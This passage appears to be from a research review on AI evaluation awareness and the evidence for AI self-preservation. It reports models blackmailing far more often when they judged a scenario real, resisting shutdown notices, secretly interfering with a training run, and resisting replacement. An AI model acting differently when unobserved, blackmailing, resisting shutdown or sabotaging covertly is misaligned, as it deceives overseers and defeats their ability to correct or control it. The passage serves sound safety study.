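Under its constitution, Claude should behave the same way "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Models often treat a scenario as a possible test, and they sometimes behave differently when they do. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. In 324 of 500 trials, it stated that it was in an evaluation, and it attempted blackmail in 6.5% of those. In the 107 trials where it stated that the situation was real, it attempted blackmail in 55.1%.

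If the stated beliefs caused the difference, tests could seriously underestimate how badly a model would behave in real use. But an existing inclination towards blackmail might instead have led the model to describe the situation as real. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse. Researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance that it must comply with a shutdown notice at once. In 89% of the episodes in which it didn't, it raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. A model that treats the notice as an obstacle in a puzzle may try to get past it. In the simulation with the disputed training run, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible evaluation in 12 of 20 trials. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small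 to mean much.

Telling a model that it is in a test also has mixed results. In the two-role experiment, adding the sentence "This is an evaluation" lowered the rate of contradictions from 33.2% to 19.7% in the reasoning version of the larger Qwen model, but left the other version's rate about the same. So researchers can't correct for suspicion by assuming that it always improves or always worsens a model's behavior.

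### How strong the evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control, including self-preservation. Three of its researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, covered the whole property and would apply outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", the same grade as for most of the other properties. The grade describes how good the evidence is and whether it supports or counts against the property, not how likely a system is to have it.

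None of the 19 studies did well at showing that its results would apply to real use. The review also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results over null results. But it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and its researchers warn that more capable ones may behave differently. The later work on replacement and on models that protect each other adds many examples of resistance, but most of it still relies on invented companies, assigned roles and prompts that the models may recognise as tests.
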